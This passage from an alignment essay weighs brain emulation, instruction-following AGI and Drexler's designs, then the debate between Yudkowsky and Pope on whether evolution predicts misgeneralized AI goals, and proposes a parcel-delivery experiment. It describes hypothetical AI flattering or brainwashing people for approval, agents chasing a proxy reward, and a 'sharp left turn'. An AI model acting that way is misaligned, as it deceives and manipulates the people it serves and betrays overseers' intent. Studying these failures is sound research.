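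But an emulation depends on an accurate scan and simulation. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica may behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs, and note that even identical twins can lead very different lives. If a simulation set the strength of a dopamine signal slightly too high, the copy of a careful person might seem convincing at first but be gambling six months later, like the patients on dopamine agonists. Byrnes also expects that getting emulations to run without dangerous long-term changes in personality will be hard and slow.

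Even a perfect emulation of a person would lose safeguards that lie outside the brain, such as friends who notice when the person is behaving oddly. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain, a friend's five-second pause before answering would seem to last 83 minutes. The emulation could slow down to talk, but it would lose much of the advantage that made it worth building. It could talk to other emulations instead, though copies of the same person would be poor checks on one another. Byrnes concludes that some of his worries about human-like AGI also apply to emulations, especially those about imbalances of power and new technology.

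Emulations may also arrive too late. Byrnes wants people to develop brain scanning before anyone invents brain-like AGI. If AGI comes first, its makers might have only months or a couple of years to invent a way to record trillions of connections in a human brain, perhaps with injected nanobots. He thinks they would be unlikely to succeed, even with superhuman help. It is therefore reasonable to work towards emulation, but it is not yet an available option.

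Seth Herd, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and spent about 23 years studying neural network models of the brain, no longer endorses its "rather optimistic conclusions", for similar reasons. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he wrote that he still endorsed much of the paper's logic, but that he had only half endorsed the conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. He gave two reasons in a comment below the post. A human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, people do not behave well outside the particular societies they live in, and an AGI would not be living in one.

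Herd's change of mind is not evidence in itself, and the other three authors may not share it. But his second reason is a problem for the paper because it applies even if the copying succeeds completely. It would be less of a problem if engineers could place the AGI among other agents of similar power that could notice and punish bad behaviour. Humans would then have to hope that those agents punished each other for harming humans, not just for harming one another.

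### Motives that no person has

Herd increasingly suspects that people should actively build language models with human-like memory and planning, partly because such models reason in English, which people can read. In *My research agenda and work*, he calls them "loosely brainlike AGI". But he would not copy human motives. He expects developers to build an AGI whose central aim is to follow instructions, which he thinks is easier than giving it good values of its own. Its mind would be partly human-like, but no healthy person has following instructions as a central aim.

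Byrnes distinguishes a "controlled AGI", whose makers decide what it should try to do and build it to do that, from a "social-instinct AGI", whose makers rely on social drives to shape its goals. He wants researchers to pursue both, since either may prove impossible and each could borrow from the other. But he is more hopeful about the social-instinct approach, because nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

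He is particularly doubtful about a machine that just wants to help. If it wants people's approval now, it will flatter them. If it wants their approval eventually, it may brainwash them. These are fair objections to a machine that seeks approval, but a machine that follows instructions need not seek it. A satnav told to find the shortest route gives the same answer whether or not the driver likes it. It is not yet known whether engineers can give anything as capable as an AGI such a simple relation to its instructions. Herd also admits that his approach has serious problems, including that it would let selfish people seize control.

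The engineer Eric Drexler argues that an AGI need not be like a person or an animal. Animals evolved as single actors, each with one body, one point of view and a struggle to survive and reproduce. A company could instead use one AI system to propose designs, another to look for dangers and a third to estimate costs, with none of them having long-term goals of its own. *Bounded Alignment* takes nearly the opposite view, that people should base their expectations of AGI much more on animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist.

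Drexler is right that evolution's constraints do not bind engineers, and the wide range of work that language models already do makes his view more plausible than it would have been ten years ago. But he has shown only that another kind of design is possible, not that it would be safer. Developers also have commercial reasons to combine such systems into a single agent that can run a project for months without supervision. The safety claim needs an attainable alternative that people could verify, and no one has yet verified a working example of either controlled AGI or Drexler's approach.

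### Contraception and ice cream

Most of the alternatives would get their goals from training, so it matters whether a trained mind ends up with the goal its trainers intended. Yudkowsky often argues from human evolution that it does not. For hundreds of thousands of generations, natural selection favoured people who left many copies of their genes. Yet people do not care about those copies as such. They use contraception, and they prefer ice cream to the foods that kept their ancestors alive. If such long training for a single result produced minds that want something else, he sees little reason to expect better from training an AI.

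In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that training an AI corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. The animals of one generation perform billions of steps of learning between them. When they die, nearly everything they have learned is lost, and the balance of inherited traits shifts very slightly. Evolution therefore trains genes, which set up the brain's learning rules and rewards. It never directly trains an adult's desires, whereas developers directly train an AI's desires when they adjust the connections of its network.

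On this view, contraception is not a case of a mind abandoning its training. People who use it grew up with modern rewards from the start, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved to a modern city. Their ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for caring about it, whereas a language model learns a good deal about human values from what it reads. Pope argues that people want more ice cream simply because their brains rewarded them when they ate it, and concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for doing bad things. Pope accepts that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

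The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. People who expect such a leap cite how quickly human abilities grew once civilisation began. Pope attributes that growth to culture, which let each generation keep some of what the last had learned, and argues that AI developers should not expect the same leap because they already preserve what their systems learn. This slightly oversimplifies evolution, since young songbirds learn songs from older ones and other animals pass on skills too. But Pope's argument still holds, because people do this on a vastly larger scale.

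Pope compared evolution to a carmaker that fits its cars with landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other carmakers could learn nothing from its accidents. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, writing that if a major company really did this and still dominated the market, that would be worth knowing. Pope replied that he meant the example to show two situations that look alike but have quite different causes. Evolution is not a human organisation, he argued, so its failures are no guide to those of human organisations.

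Pope's argument about contraception is more convincing, at least for today's language models, but brain-like AGI is different. A programmer who writes innate drives for such a machine, and then lets it learn what to want from its own experience, is in much the same position as evolution, because both set the rewards but not the desires that result. Unlike evolution, the programmer has foresight and can inspect the result and try again. Even so, people who want to copy human drives should take the example of ice cream more seriously than people who train language models need to.

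Pope says that evolution stops being evidence about leaps in AI abilities if people understand what caused the human leap and that cause can't operate in AI development. By the same reasoning, he should accept the comparison if someone found that the cause does operate there. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want engineers to be able to say that AIs developed in a certain way all behave in the same general manner, even when their inputs vary wildly.

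An experiment could test both views on a small scale. Suppose that researchers want agents to deliver parcels in simulated towns where every recipient lives behind a blue door. They give an agent a point each time it brings a parcel to a blue door. They then make new towns where doors have random colours, and compare three groups:

- agents trained in the old towns, which move to the new ones and stop learning
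- agents trained in the old towns, which move and keep learning from the same points
- new agents trained only in the new towns, with the same points.

The new agents would almost certainly learn to visit blue doors and ignore the recipients. They are in the position of people who grew up with ice cream. Pope's argument implies that the agents that stop learning should stray less, especially if they understood what a delivery was before training. If they strayed as often, his distinction would matter much less than he thinks. The agents that keep learning are the closest to a brain-like AGI. If they gradually came to ignore the recipients, that would be a warning to anyone who plans to give a machine human drives and deploy it in a world unlike the one those drives evolved in.

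A bad result would probably trouble Pope more than a good one would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Those two expect that researchers could solve the problem given many decades and unlimited attempts, but think there would be no second attempt with a superintelligence. An agent that reliably delivers parcels has not yet had the chance to do serious harm.
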